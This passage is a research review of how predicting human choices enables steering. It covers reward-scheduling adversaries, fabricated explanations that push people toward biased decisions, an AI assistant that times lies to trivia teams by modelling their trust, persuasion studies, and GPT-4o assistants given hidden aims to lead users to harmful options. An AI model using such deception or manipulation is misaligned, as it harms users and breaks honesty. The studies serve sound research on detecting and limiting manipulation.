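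A person's own choices are a more direct source of information. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) describe people by a type vector, a list of scores from 1 to 5 on up to five traits: altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. They put each possible vector into a prompt, had GPT-4.1 play ten roles in eight classic economic games, and looked for the vectors that brought the model's choices closest to people's.

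The data contain 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people, mostly made in classrooms and often unpaid. Without a type vector, GPT-4.1 tended to make the same one or two choices in each game. Mixtures of types based on three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) reproduced most of the variety in human play.

The researchers could match types to only the 1,734 people who had played at least five roles. With the best single trait, the typical gap between a person's choices and those of their best-fitting type was 13% of the range of possible choices, down from 29% with no trait. Even with all five traits, 448 of them had no type that came within 10%.

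A model can fit past choices closely just because it is flexible. Jackson's team also tried irrelevant traits, such as liking the colour orange or milk in coffee. Even these improved the fit, because changing them made the model's choices vary. Economic traits still gave a closer fit once the researchers used two or more.

The real test was to predict a game that had played no part in choosing the person's type. For comparison, the researchers trained a machine-learning program on how other people had played that game, and gave it the person's choices in the remaining games. Relative to this program's error, the errors were:

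| Prediction | Error relative to the trained program |
|---|---|
| Uniform random guess | 1.73 |
| Choice of a randomly selected other person | 1.43 |
| Best type vector | 1.11 |
| Trained program | 1.00 |

The type vectors use no data on how people play the new game, yet they improve on copying a random person by about three quarters as much as the program does. This score is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best number of traits for each game after seeing the results.

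Copying a random person's choice is also a weak baseline. If choices in a game were spread evenly from 0 to 100, copying someone at random would miss by 33 points on average, while guessing 50 for everyone would miss by 25. If the same ratio held in these games, guessing the typical choice for everyone would score about 1.07, slightly better than the type vectors and not much worse than the trained program. This is only a rough check, because real choices were not spread evenly. But it suggests that if we already know what people usually do in a game, knowing how a person played several other games may add little.

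Choices in the same kind of task seem to improve predictions more. Five answers about lotteries noticeably improved predictions of what Zurich students would pay for other lotteries. Peterson's team likewise adjusted their mixture of theories to individual participants and predicted further choices between gambles with an average squared error of 0.058. That was only 8% lower than the error of 0.063 for a version of prospect theory fitted in the same way.

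### Digital twins and people's consistency

Some researchers give a language model a detailed record of one person, such as a long interview or hundreds of survey answers, and have it respond as that person would. They call the result a digital twin. Joon Sung Park and colleagues have simulated 1,000 people individually. Tianyi Peng and colleagues criticize such twins, comparing them to funhouse mirrors, which distort what they reflect.

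People don't always give the same answer twice, so a twin can't be expected to match every answer. A natural solution is to ask people the same questions again later and compare the twin's accuracy with their own consistency. But a person's consistency is not the predictability ceiling. Take someone who gives their preferred answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of their answers agree with probability

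0.8² + 0.2² = 68%.

Suppose a person choosing between two options picks the one they prefer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. Their earlier answer would match their later one 68% of the time, while a predictor that knew their preference would be right 80% of the time. A digital twin that was right 61% of the time would be about 90% as accurate as the person's own earlier answer, but it would achieve only about a third of the possible improvement over a coin flip, from 50% to 80%.

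This calculation assumes that answers vary at random. If people instead remember their earlier answers and repeat them, they look more predictable than they would be on a new question. A convincing test of a twin therefore also has to show that the twin beats guessing the most common answer, which needs no personal data.

### Getting people to reveal more

A chatbot that lacks personal information can ask for it. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports that chatbots designed to extract personal data can get users to reveal up to 12.5 times more of it. A system can collect a detailed record this way without having to infer facts from small clues. The figure measures how much people disclosed, and how much those disclosures would improve predictions of a later choice depends on how closely they relate to it. The results from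 economic games suggest that even a person's real decisions can be of little use for predicting a different kind of decision.

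## When does predicting a choice let a system change it?

A system can use its predictions to change people's choices only if it controls something they respond to, such as a price, a message or a reward. It also has to predict how responses differ between people or moments, so that it can select whom to treat differently, or when. And people have to keep responding in the same way once the system starts to steer them. An online shop that tests different messages on its customers may meet all three conditions, but a model trained only on old sales records may not meet any of them.

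### An example with two messages

Suppose 20% of a shop's customers buy a product without prompting, and the shop can send each customer one of two messages. Half the customers respond better to message A and half to message B.

| | No message | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the customers | 20% buy | 26% buy | 22% buy |
| The other half | 20% buy | 22% buy | 26% buy |

If everyone gets the same message, 24% buy. If the shop guesses each customer's group with accuracy q and sends the message that suits that group, the percentage who buy is

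26q + 22(1 − q) = 22 + 4q.

If the shop sorts customers with 70% accuracy, 24.8% of them buy, and with perfect sorting, 26% do. Among 10,000 customers, sending everyone message A produces 400 extra sales, and sorting with 70% accuracy adds another 80. The shop gains much more from having a message that works than from knowing which message to send each customer.

Sorting helps here only because the same message changes different people's choices by different amounts (a differential effect). If message A raised every customer's chance of buying to 26% and message B raised it only to 22%, the shop should send A to everyone. As long as messages cost nothing to send, knowing in advance exactly who was going to buy would not help the shop raise the buying rate above 26%.

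When everyone gets the same message, always predicting "won't buy" is right 76% of the time, but it can't help the shop choose between messages A and B. The shop can't observe what the same customer would have done after the other message, so it can only estimate the difference by sending the messages at random and comparing the results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a four-percentage-point difference within one group, it would have to send each message to about 1,800 members of that group.

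### Who will act and who will respond

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) examined whom to contact when a system can contact only some people. It tested reminders to renew financial aid applications early in a field experiment with more than 53,000 college students. Targeting students whose predicted chance of renewing was in the middle was most effective, while targeting those least likely to renew was detrimental.

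In one year of the experiment, nudging everyone raised early renewals by 6.4 percentage points, from an average of 37%. The researchers estimate that nudging only the half of students selected by their preferred policy would achieve about 75% of this benefit. This implies an average effect of 9.6 points on the selected half and 3.2 points on the rest.

One possible reason is that people who are nearly certain to do something, or nearly certain not to, are hard to influence. Suppose a reminder raises everyone's odds of renewing by half. A student with a 50% chance of renewing would now have a 60% chance, a gain of ten points. A student with a 5% chance would gain only 2.3 points, and one with a 95% chance only 1.6. Forecasting what students would do without a reminder therefore helped in choosing whom to remind, but the researchers needed the experiment to learn how to use the forecasts.

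### Training a program to steer people

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) reports the most direct test of whether a model of human choice can be used to control people. In the main experiment, people chose 100 times between a square on the left of a screen and one on the right. After each choice, a smiling or sad face showed whether they had earned a cent. Before each choice, a program called the adversary assigned a reward to the left square, the right square, both or neither. It was designed to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

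The adversary had to put exactly 25 rewards behind each square over the 100 choices. If a square still needed as many rewards as there were choices left, it received one on each of them. Without this rule the task would be trivial, since the adversary could put every reward behind the target.

An adversary that learned by trial and error on real people would need far too many of them. Dezfouli's team therefore built a learner model to stand in for people while developing a steering strategy. The model is a small neural network with a memory, trained on the choices of 484 people who had done the same task without the adversary. After each choice, the network updates its memory with what the person chose and whether the choice earned a reward, then gives a probability for each possible next choice.

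The researchers then froze the learner model and trained the adversary against it with reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and error. The adversary earned a point each time the model chose the target. They trained many versions of the adversary and kept the one that did best in 2,000 simulated games.

Finally, the researchers tested this version on 157 new people. The learner model now tracked each person's choices instead of making its own. It passed its current memory to the adversary, which used it to place the next rewards.

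The 157 people chose the target square 70% of the time, although both squares carried the same number of rewards. The adversary had achieved 76.4% against the learner model. If equal rewards would otherwise produce an even split, about three quarters of the simulated effect carried over to people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been smaller because these people differed from the 484 in the training data. The adversary could also exploit any mistakes in the learner model, and tricks that depended on those mistakes would have failed on people.

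### How the adversary timed its rewards

People saw only the result of the square they chose, and the adversary used this to hide rewards from them. It put rewards behind the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and behind the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one. The following made-up example shows how this works.

| Chance of choosing the target | Reward behind target | Reward behind other square | Person's choice | What the person sees |
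|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | yes | no | target | reward |
| 85% | no | yes | target | no reward |
| 80% | yes | yes | target | reward |
| 75% | no | no | other | no reward |
| 80% | yes | no | target | reward |

The person has tried the target in four rounds and got a reward in three of them. They have tried the other square once and got no reward, and they can't know that it held two rewards as well.

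The better the adversary can predict a choice, the more of the other square's rewards it can hide. If it places all the rewards for both squares at moments when the person has a 90% chance of choosing the target, the person sees, on average, 22.5 of the target's 25 rewards and only 2.5 of the other square's. Someone who flipped a coin for every choice would see an average of 12.5 of each, whatever the adversary did. The coin-flipper would also earn 25 cents on average, the same as someone who always chose the same square.

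In simulations against the learner model, the adversary often began with a run of target rewards, then gave them less regularly to save some for later. When the model tried the other square, the adversary briefly increased the target's rewards to draw the model back. Some simulated players tended to return to the target right after trying the other square without reward. With these players, the adversary put rewards behind the other square just after such a try, when they were about to switch back.

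These tactics were specific to how people learn. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates each option's value and updates the estimate after every reward. That adversary got the algorithm to choose the target 73.4% of the time. When they swapped the two adversaries, the one trained for people achieved only 55.2% against Q-learning, and the one trained for Q-learning achieved 58.1% against the model of people. Most of the adversary's success therefore came from having a roughly correct model of the learner it faced.

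### Causing errors and building trust

In a second experiment, the adversary controlled only the order in which symbols appeared. People had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The common symbol appeared 315 times and the rare one 35 times. Dezfouli's team trained a learner model on data from 770 people who had seen the symbols in random order, then trained an adversary to find an order that caused more mistakes.

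With this order, a new group of 139 people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. People had been more likely to press the bar by mistake later in the task, so the adversary moved more of the rare symbols towards the end. It could not put them all there, because then people would have needed to stay alert only briefly.

The adversary in this experiment received no information about the individual participant, so it relied entirely on how people behave on average. The effect was small, about two extra errors in 350 responses, and the groups compared were tested at different times. The researchers left out anyone who made 32 or more errors, so the result applies to people who were paying reasonable attention.

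The third experiment was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person playing the investor receives 20 units of money and can send any amount I to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns some amount R. The investor ends the round with 20 − I + R and the trustee with 3I − R. Sending money can leave the investor with more than 20 units, but the trustee earns most in any single round by returning nothing.

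People played as investors and the adversary as trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues first had 232 people play against a trustee that returned random shares. People generally invested more after a larger repayment. The researchers then trained a learner model on these games and used it to train two adversaries. One was rewarded for earning as much as possible over the ten rounds, and the other for making the two players' total earnings as equal as possible.

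The profit-making adversary began with large repayments, then cut them sharply once people were investing more, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little at the start, it sometimes returned as much as 75% to encourage them. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than the random trustee.

The fair adversary, which played against 155 people, also had to influence how much they invested. The two players earn the same in a round if

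20 − I + R = 3I − R, or R = 2I − 10.

If an investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30 and can equalize earnings at 20 each by returning 10. But if the investor sends fewer than 5, the trustee earns less than the investor even if it returns nothing. The fair adversary therefore repaid large amounts early on to encourage investment, and later repaid amounts that matched what people had sent. It produced a smaller gap in earnings than either the random trustee or the profit-making one.

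The same learner model served both purposes, and the two adversaries could look alike in the early rounds. An investor can't tell from a generous first repayment whether the trustee is building trust to share the gains or to take them.

All three learner models were trained on data in which what the adversary would later control already varied. Rewards came at different times, symbols appeared in random order, and the trustee made random repayments. The models could therefore learn how people respond to these changes. A model trained only on people whose trustee always returned half would have had little basis for predicting what they do after getting nothing back.

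### Formal models against intuition

The two-square task came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They wanted to test whether using quantitative models of choice, which they call choice engineering, influences people more effectively than using general psychological principles, which they call choice architecture. Competitors had to make people favour one of two options under the same rule of 25 rewards per option. They could submit a static schedule, fixed in advance, or a dynamic program that responded to each person's choices.

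Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein published the results, based on more than 3,000 participants, in 2025. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition*, the models were more effective than psychological intuition. The best model-based schedule used CATIE, a model of how people learn from experience, and outperformed one based on Q-learning.

But the most successful entry began with a hunch. Its two designers were doctoral students at the time, and in *Behind RaCaS* one of them describes testing early schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic behind the rewards. The students suspected that people are attracted to an option they think they understand, even when it gives no more reward than the alternative.

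The dynamic program RaCaS gave the target option a pattern of rewards that people could discover. The gaps between rewards grew as a person kept choosing the target, and the pattern became less predictable for a while if the person tried the other option. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, more than with any other static or dynamic entry.

The same two students also designed a static schedule by intuition. It placed the target's rewards early, and placed the other option's rewards late or at points when people were unlikely to check that option, such as just after a reward on the target. People chose the target about 64% of the time, which was not significantly different from the result for the winning static schedule. A good model may beat the average intuitive design, but the best intuitive designs in this competition were at least competitive with it, so the evidence that formal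 models beat intuition is weaker than the university's summary suggests.

Much of the steering may not have depended on following the individual. The fixed schedule moved choices 14 points from an even split without any information about the person, while RaCaS moved them about 20. If the two groups of participants were similar, a designer who treated everyone the same could achieve around 70% of the effect. Dezfouli's neural network, which tracked each person's choices, achieved almost exactly the same result as RaCaS in a separate experiment.

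Sophisticated psychology may add little to a system's influence in conversation either. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) found that chatbots with a hidden goal shifted people's choices about as much without established psychological strategies as with them.

### Predictable people who are hard to steer

Some predictable behaviour has little to do with anything a system might control. In *Using deep learning to predict human decisions*, Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz (2022) studied 965 people who each chose 150 times among four doors with slowly changing rewards. The researchers trained several models to predict the choices of people not in the training data.

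| Model | Next choice predicted |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, which assumes that people seek rewards | 68.2% |
| Neural network that saw the last four choices but no rewards | 69.9% |
| Neural network that saw the last four choices and their rewards | 72.3% |

A network given no information about rewards predicted people's choices slightly better than a model built entirely around rewards. Choices contain some indirect information about rewards, because people tend to repeat choices that earn high rewards. But the full network's advantage over Q-learning was largest when no door was clearly best, which was when people seemed to explore in habitual patterns, such as trying the doors in a certain order.

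For some participants, Q-learning predicted choices poorly but the full network predicted them well. Their choices appeared to depend little on the rewards they received, so a system that controls only the rewards could predict these choices but would have little means of changing them. This task didn't pay for performance, so there may be fewer such people when money is at stake.

In the two-square task, too, some people are easier to steer than others. George, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Attractor Inversion*, fitted very small neural networks to people's choices in this task and the one with rare symbols. They classified 36% of people as resistant to steering. The strength of the adversary's effect on a person correlated with that person's behaviour before the steering began (with a magnitude of 0.60), so a system could partly predict who would be easy to steer.

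George and colleagues propose using the same models to detect steering. Their method estimates the preference a user would settle into if one option kept giving no reward. People's estimated preference leaned slightly toward one option in ordinary play and more strongly toward the other under the adversary. An auditor could fit a model to a platform's records and flag users whose estimates had moved outside the normal range. The auditor would need a record of how people behave without steering, which a platform that has always shaped its users' rewards may not have.

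### Altered explanations

A system can also steer people through the reasons it gives. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested this with AI systems that advise a person who makes the final decision. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a piece of text was biased or toxic. For each case, they saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each feature had contributed to that recommendation.

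Li and Yin first collected 15 decisions each from 272 people. Some saw explanations from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, and others saw explanations in which the researchers had randomly removed or exaggerated some scores. This variation allowed a neural network to learn how changing an explanation affects the decision. The network predicted people's decisions correctly 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task.

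They then used the network to search for explanations that would make a target decision as likely as possible. The search started from random scores and needed no access to the AI that had made the recommendation, so the explanations had no connection to that AI's reasons. The scores only had to add up in favour of the recommendation, which many different sets of scores can do. If the AI recommends "high income", an explanation with one score of +0.9 and several that add up to −0.8 still supports it on balance, but a reader may mostly notice the reasons against.

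In one test, the researchers chose explanations to make people's decisions unfair. For example, they tried to make participants judge that men had high incomes and women low ones, or that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. They compared how often participants wrongly answered "yes" or "no" for different groups. Altered explanations significantly widened the gap in wrong "yes" answers for income and reoffending, and the gap in wrong "no" answers for biased text. For toxic text, the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

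This is good evidence that the altered explanations had some effect, though it never appeared on both measures in the same task. The comparison doesn't show how much the network's predictions contributed, because no group saw untargeted meaningless explanations. Any explanation unrelated to the case might have led people to decide less fairly.

A second test makes that less likely. Li and Yin used the same method to steer people towards decisions that were probably correct. They estimated which decisions these were by combining the AI's recommendation with people's independent judgement. Participants became significantly more accurate in three of the four tasks. They did not in the toxic text task, perhaps because they were already right more than 80% of the time. Meaningless explanations could hardly make people more accurate, so the network must have learned something useful about how people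 respond.

Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones, whether the changes were harmful or helpful. This suggests that asking people how much they trust a system is a poor way to detect this kind of steering, though some participants may have noticed something. *When AI Persuades* (2026), a study of misleading explanations, measures an attack's success by self-reported trust in wrong answers. By that measure, Li and Yin's altered explanations would have seemed to have no effect, because they changed decisions but not trust.

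The network needed only moderate accuracy to be useful. It was right about 65% of the time on the biased text task, the lowest of the four tasks, yet the altered explanations changed decisions on that task in both tests. The search compares many possible explanations for the same case, so the network mainly has to rank them correctly, which it can do even if it often mispredicts the decision itself.

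### Misleading advice to a team

People will stop listening to a dishonest adviser if they keep finding out that its advice was wrong, a problem that Li and Yin's system did not face. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues studied this in *Learning to Lie* (2025) with 25 teams of three students, who answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered individually, saw the AI's answer, discussed the question and divided points among themselves and the AI. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, then learned the correct answer.

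For the first ten rounds, the AI answered honestly and was right 75% of the time. In each of the remaining 15, it decided whether to lie. When it lied, it gave the same answer as the team's most accurate member so far, if that person was wrong in that round. The false answer then had the support of someone the team had reason to trust.

To decide when to lie, the AI used a model of how the team's trust would change. One version used a formula from psychology, in which average trust in an adviser who has been right s times and wrong f times is

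(1 + as) / (2 + as + bf),

where a and b measure how strongly people react to successes and failures. The researchers adjusted the result so that each person's trust in all the others added up to 1. If a and b are both 1, an assistant that has been right eight times and wrong twice has a trust of 9/12, or 75%, before this adjustment. Four lies in a row would reduce it to 9/16, or 56%. The other version used a neural network, trained on how earlier teams had divided their points.

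The AI that used the neural network significantly lowered the scores of its 13 teams. Scores also fell in the 12 teams that faced the AI using the formula, but by an amount that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.12). The two AIs' effects differed significantly, so the better model of trust may have made the AI more harmful. In the 2025 version of the study, the formula predicted how people divided their points less well than assuming they gave everyone an equal share. In a revised version, Musaffar and colleagues (2026) report that the formula is not much worse than the neural network at predicting how people judge their teammates.

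Comparing the attackers doesn't fully isolate the effect of their different models. The researchers also gave them different goals, and the neural network planned only five rounds ahead while the other version planned the whole game. All 25 teams faced a dishonest AI after round ten, so there was no comparison group to show how scores would have changed with an honest one. A team whose AI lied at random would also have helped show how much the planned timing mattered, since false answers can lower a team's score without it.

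Teams facing the more harmful AI learned to give its answers fewer and fewer points, but by then it had already done them a lot of harm. Teams did not learn to rely more on their best member or less on their worst, perhaps because the AI's support for the best member's mistakes made that person look less reliable.

When people discover an adviser's lies, they therefore trust it less, which limits how much it can mislead them later. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, describe this as a self-limiting loop, in which visible errors reduce people's reliance on an AI and so reduce the harm from later errors. In their simulations, a few well-timed attacks could be more effective than frequent ones. The profit-making trustee followed a similar pattern, repaying generously at first and keeping everything at the end.

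### Outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments had little reason to resist. Dezfouli's team paid them 40 cents for taking part, plus a cent for each reward or unit of money earned. Someone who suspected a trick behind the two squares could gain at most a few cents by working it out. People choosing a job or a mortgage would probably think harder and ask for advice, but many everyday choices, such as which video to watch next, have equally low stakes.

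The adversary also controlled everything people knew about the two squares. If people had seen after each choice whether the other square would have given a reward, everyone would have seen 25 rewards behind each square, and the adversary could have influenced them only through the order of the rewards. Outside a laboratory, people can often compare prices, read reviews or talk to someone who chose differently. A single shop or app rarely controls all of these sources, although it may control most of what people see while using it.

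It is less clear whether people would keep responding the same way. In rock-paper-scissors, students dropped their simpler habits when a program exploited them, and players in a market game learned to manipulate the algorithms that were predicting them. The steering experiments gave people less opportunity to adapt because they were short, with 100 choices in the two-square task and ten rounds in the trust game, and participants didn't know that a program was trying to influence them.

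Whether people notice the manipulation probably depends on whether they learn the correct answer. Musaffar's teams saw it after every round and gradually lost trust. Li and Yin report giving participants correct answers only for five practice cases, and those participants rated the altered explanations like any others. Many real decisions are closer to Li and Yin's study, because it can take years to learn whether advice was good. But slow feedback is also a problem for the attacker. Musaffar and colleagues point out that their model requires a record of who was right in earlier rounds, which is rarely so clear outside a trivia game.

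A system that steers people for longer can also keep learning from them. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest testing an adversary on people, retraining the learner model on their responses, and repeating this until the steering works. They expect this would often succeed, but they did not try it. Retraining would help with a known weakness of their method: an adversary can push people into situations missing from the original data, where the learner model may predict poorly. A company with millions of users could run this cycle continuously, unlike a fraudster who meets each victim once.

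Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" but its possible implications "quite staggering" in a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where he worked. The experiments showed that a program can learn to steer strangers by practising on a model of other people, but not how long the effect lasts, since nobody tested whether people still preferred the target square after the adversary stopped placing the rewards.

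## Does prediction make AI persuasion stronger?

A chatbot can persuade someone by making good arguments, by answering objections they raise during the conversation, or by tailoring its case to information it already has about them. Only the last, personalisation, requires knowing in advance how one person differs from others. In an experiment with 820 people, personal data seemed to make a chatbot much more persuasive, but in a later one with almost 77,000 people, personalisation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point. Predicting which replies work on people in general has sometimes helped more than personalisation.

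### Debates with and without personal data

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate online against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received facts about the participant, such as age, education and political leaning. The researchers collected 150 debates in each of the four conditions and measured how much participants' views moved toward their opponent's.

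Compared with a human opponent who had no personal data, GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.7%. Without the data, GPT-4 raised them by 21.3%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). Human opponents who received the data did no better than those who didn't. The journal version, published in 2025 with 900 participants, has nearly the same main result.

The 81.7% figure combines the effect of personal data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. We can isolate the effect of the data by dividing the odds ratio for personalised GPT-4 by the one for ordinary GPT-4: 1.817 / 1.213 = 1.50, or 50% higher odds. Someone with an even chance of being persuaded by ordinary GPT-4 would have a 60% chance with the personalised version. But this comparison uses only 300 debates, and a rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that the true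 increase could be anywhere from about zero to slightly more than a doubling of the odds.

### A test with 77,000 people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared personalisation with other ways to make a chatbot more persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

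The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it. Others were fine-tuned on conversations that came with this information and nine further facts, such as age, gender and political party. In the third method, a program used all this information to choose among possible replies.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
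|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 3.60 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.94 |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, open models | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in training the model | 1.59 |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, commercial models | 0.63 |
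| Personalisation, average of all methods | 0.43 |

Personalisation added about 0.4 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way, and no single method of personalising added more than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added about five times as much as personalisation did. A conversation with a model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, so personalisation would make it about 5% more effective.

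Adjusting to the other person probably explains only part of the gain from conversation. Participants typically talked for nine minutes, far longer than it takes to read 200 words, so they also saw more arguments. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original change.

### Why the two results differ

The experiments used different scales, but their results can be roughly converted. A 50% increase in the odds corresponds to about 0.22 standard deviations. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is between five and six points, more than ten times the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The two results are compatible only if the true effect in the debates was near the bottom of its wide range, which is quite possible with 150 debates per condition.

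The format may also matter, because the debates' fixed structure of opening statement, rebuttal and conclusion gave GPT-4 few chances to learn about its opponent. In the larger experiments, people usually exchanged about seven messages with the model, out of a maximum of ten. A person's reasons for opposing a policy are more useful to the model than their age or party. Advance knowledge of a person may therefore add little to a conversation but more to a single message, where the model has no replies to learn from.

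Sandra Matz and colleagues did find that AI-written messages were more persuasive when they matched the reader's psychological profile. Akbulut and colleagues review the conflicting findings and attribute some of the disagreement to differences in how researchers define and carry out personalisation.

Personalisation also helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Hackenburg's team tested eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, and telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best on average. If most people respond well to the same strategy, accurately inferring a listener's age or politics makes a model little more persuasive.

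### Predicting which reply will work

The larger study also used predictions that didn't depend on personal data. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect.

This selection works even if the predictions are poor. The best of 12 random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. If the true effects of possible replies have a standard deviation of s points, and the predictions correlate with them at r, the expected gain per reply is

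1.63 × r × s.

With a correlation of 0.3 and a standard deviation of half a point, the gain is 0.24 points per reply, or 1.7 points over seven replies if the gains add up. The correlation and standard deviation are invented, but they illustrate how a weak predictor could produce a gain close to the 2.32 points that the researchers measured on open models.

The method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about six points to nine. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their 12 replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter. Fine-tuning the open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect, so those conversations were more useful for training a predictor than as examples to copy.

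Reut Apel, Eilam Shapira and colleagues study a related kind of prediction in language-based persuasion games. An adviser reads several reviews of a hotel and shows one of them to a player, who decides whether to book. The adviser benefits from every booking, but the player benefits only if the hotel is good. The game lasts several rounds, so the player can learn how much to trust the adviser.

Shapira's team collected about 87,000 decisions from people playing against programmed advisers, then trained models to predict whether a player would book. They tested the models on advisers that were missing from the training data. This is closer to what a persuader needs than a test on familiar advisers, because a persuader who changes tactics has to know how people will react to the new ones. Adding simulated players to the training data improved accuracy by about 7% on the hardest 15% of cases.

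An adviser could use such a model to show whichever review is most likely to produce a booking. Suppose three reviews of a bad hotel have predicted booking chances of 35%, 50% and 65%. Showing the third review instead of a random one raises the chance of a booking from 50% to 65%, if the predictions are right. But the player then discovers that the hotel is bad, so an adviser who wants bookings in every round must also predict how trust will change, as Musaffar's trivia assistant did.

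### Facts, speed and accuracy

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

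The experts still lost after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said at key moments. They tied with it only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. So most of its advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, rather than from understanding the listener better than an experienced canvasser does.

The 2025 experiments also linked checkable claims to persuasion. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim that a fact-checker could verify went with about 0.30 points more persuasion. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. This link is only a correlation. Even if each claim did add 0.30 points, the number of claims would explain only about a seventh of the 2.32-point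 gain from choosing replies by their predicted effect, because that method added only about 1.15 claims per conversation on the open models.

More information isn't necessarily better, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, warns that people often confuse persuasion with manipulation. The two are hard to tell apart when a chatbot makes 25 claims in nine minutes. The listener could check any of them but will probably check very few, and may treat the number of claims as evidence.

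### Assistants with a hidden aim

Sabour and colleagues tested whether people notice when an assistant is working against them. They gave each of 233 participants three decisions, either all financial, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or all emotional, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that didn't exist and one with hidden subscription costs, and the harmful ways of coping included avoidance and self-blame. Participants rated all four options before and after talking to an assistant for at least ten turns.

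All three assistants used GPT-4o. The first was meant to help the participant. The second had a hidden aim. Its instructions awarded it 100 points for steering the participant to one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one. The third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as guilt trips, charm and false urgency.

| Assistant | Moved to a harmful option, financial | Moved to a harmful option, emotional | Switched to the good option, financial | Switched to the good option, emotional |
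|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The paper's summary gives slightly different financial figures (35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim), but the gap is large either way. The study has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In that version, the hidden aim raised the odds of preferring a harmful option by roughly five to eight times, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026).

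The list of tactics did not measurably increase how often people moved to a harmful option, but with only about 39 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real increase of ten percentage points. Changes in the ratings were less clear, since the tactics were associated with larger effects in financial decisions and smaller ones in emotional decisions.

The tactics may even have made the assistant's hidden aim easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% of participants whose assistant had only a hidden aim mentioned signs of ulterior motives without being asked, compared with 28.9% of those whose assistant also had the tactics. Even so, 78.9% of the second group called the assistant helpful.

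The experiment can't show how much personalisation contributed, because all three assistants received the participant's scores on a short personality test. Both dishonest assistants also had instructions to consider the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before each reply, so a model with only a hidden aim might have had less effect than the version without tactics. The stakes were also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by following bad advice.

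### Google DeepMind's tests

Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger comparison at Google DeepMind with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. Their nine studies had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The researchers gave two versions of the model a covert goal, but told one to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive or invent facts. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments.

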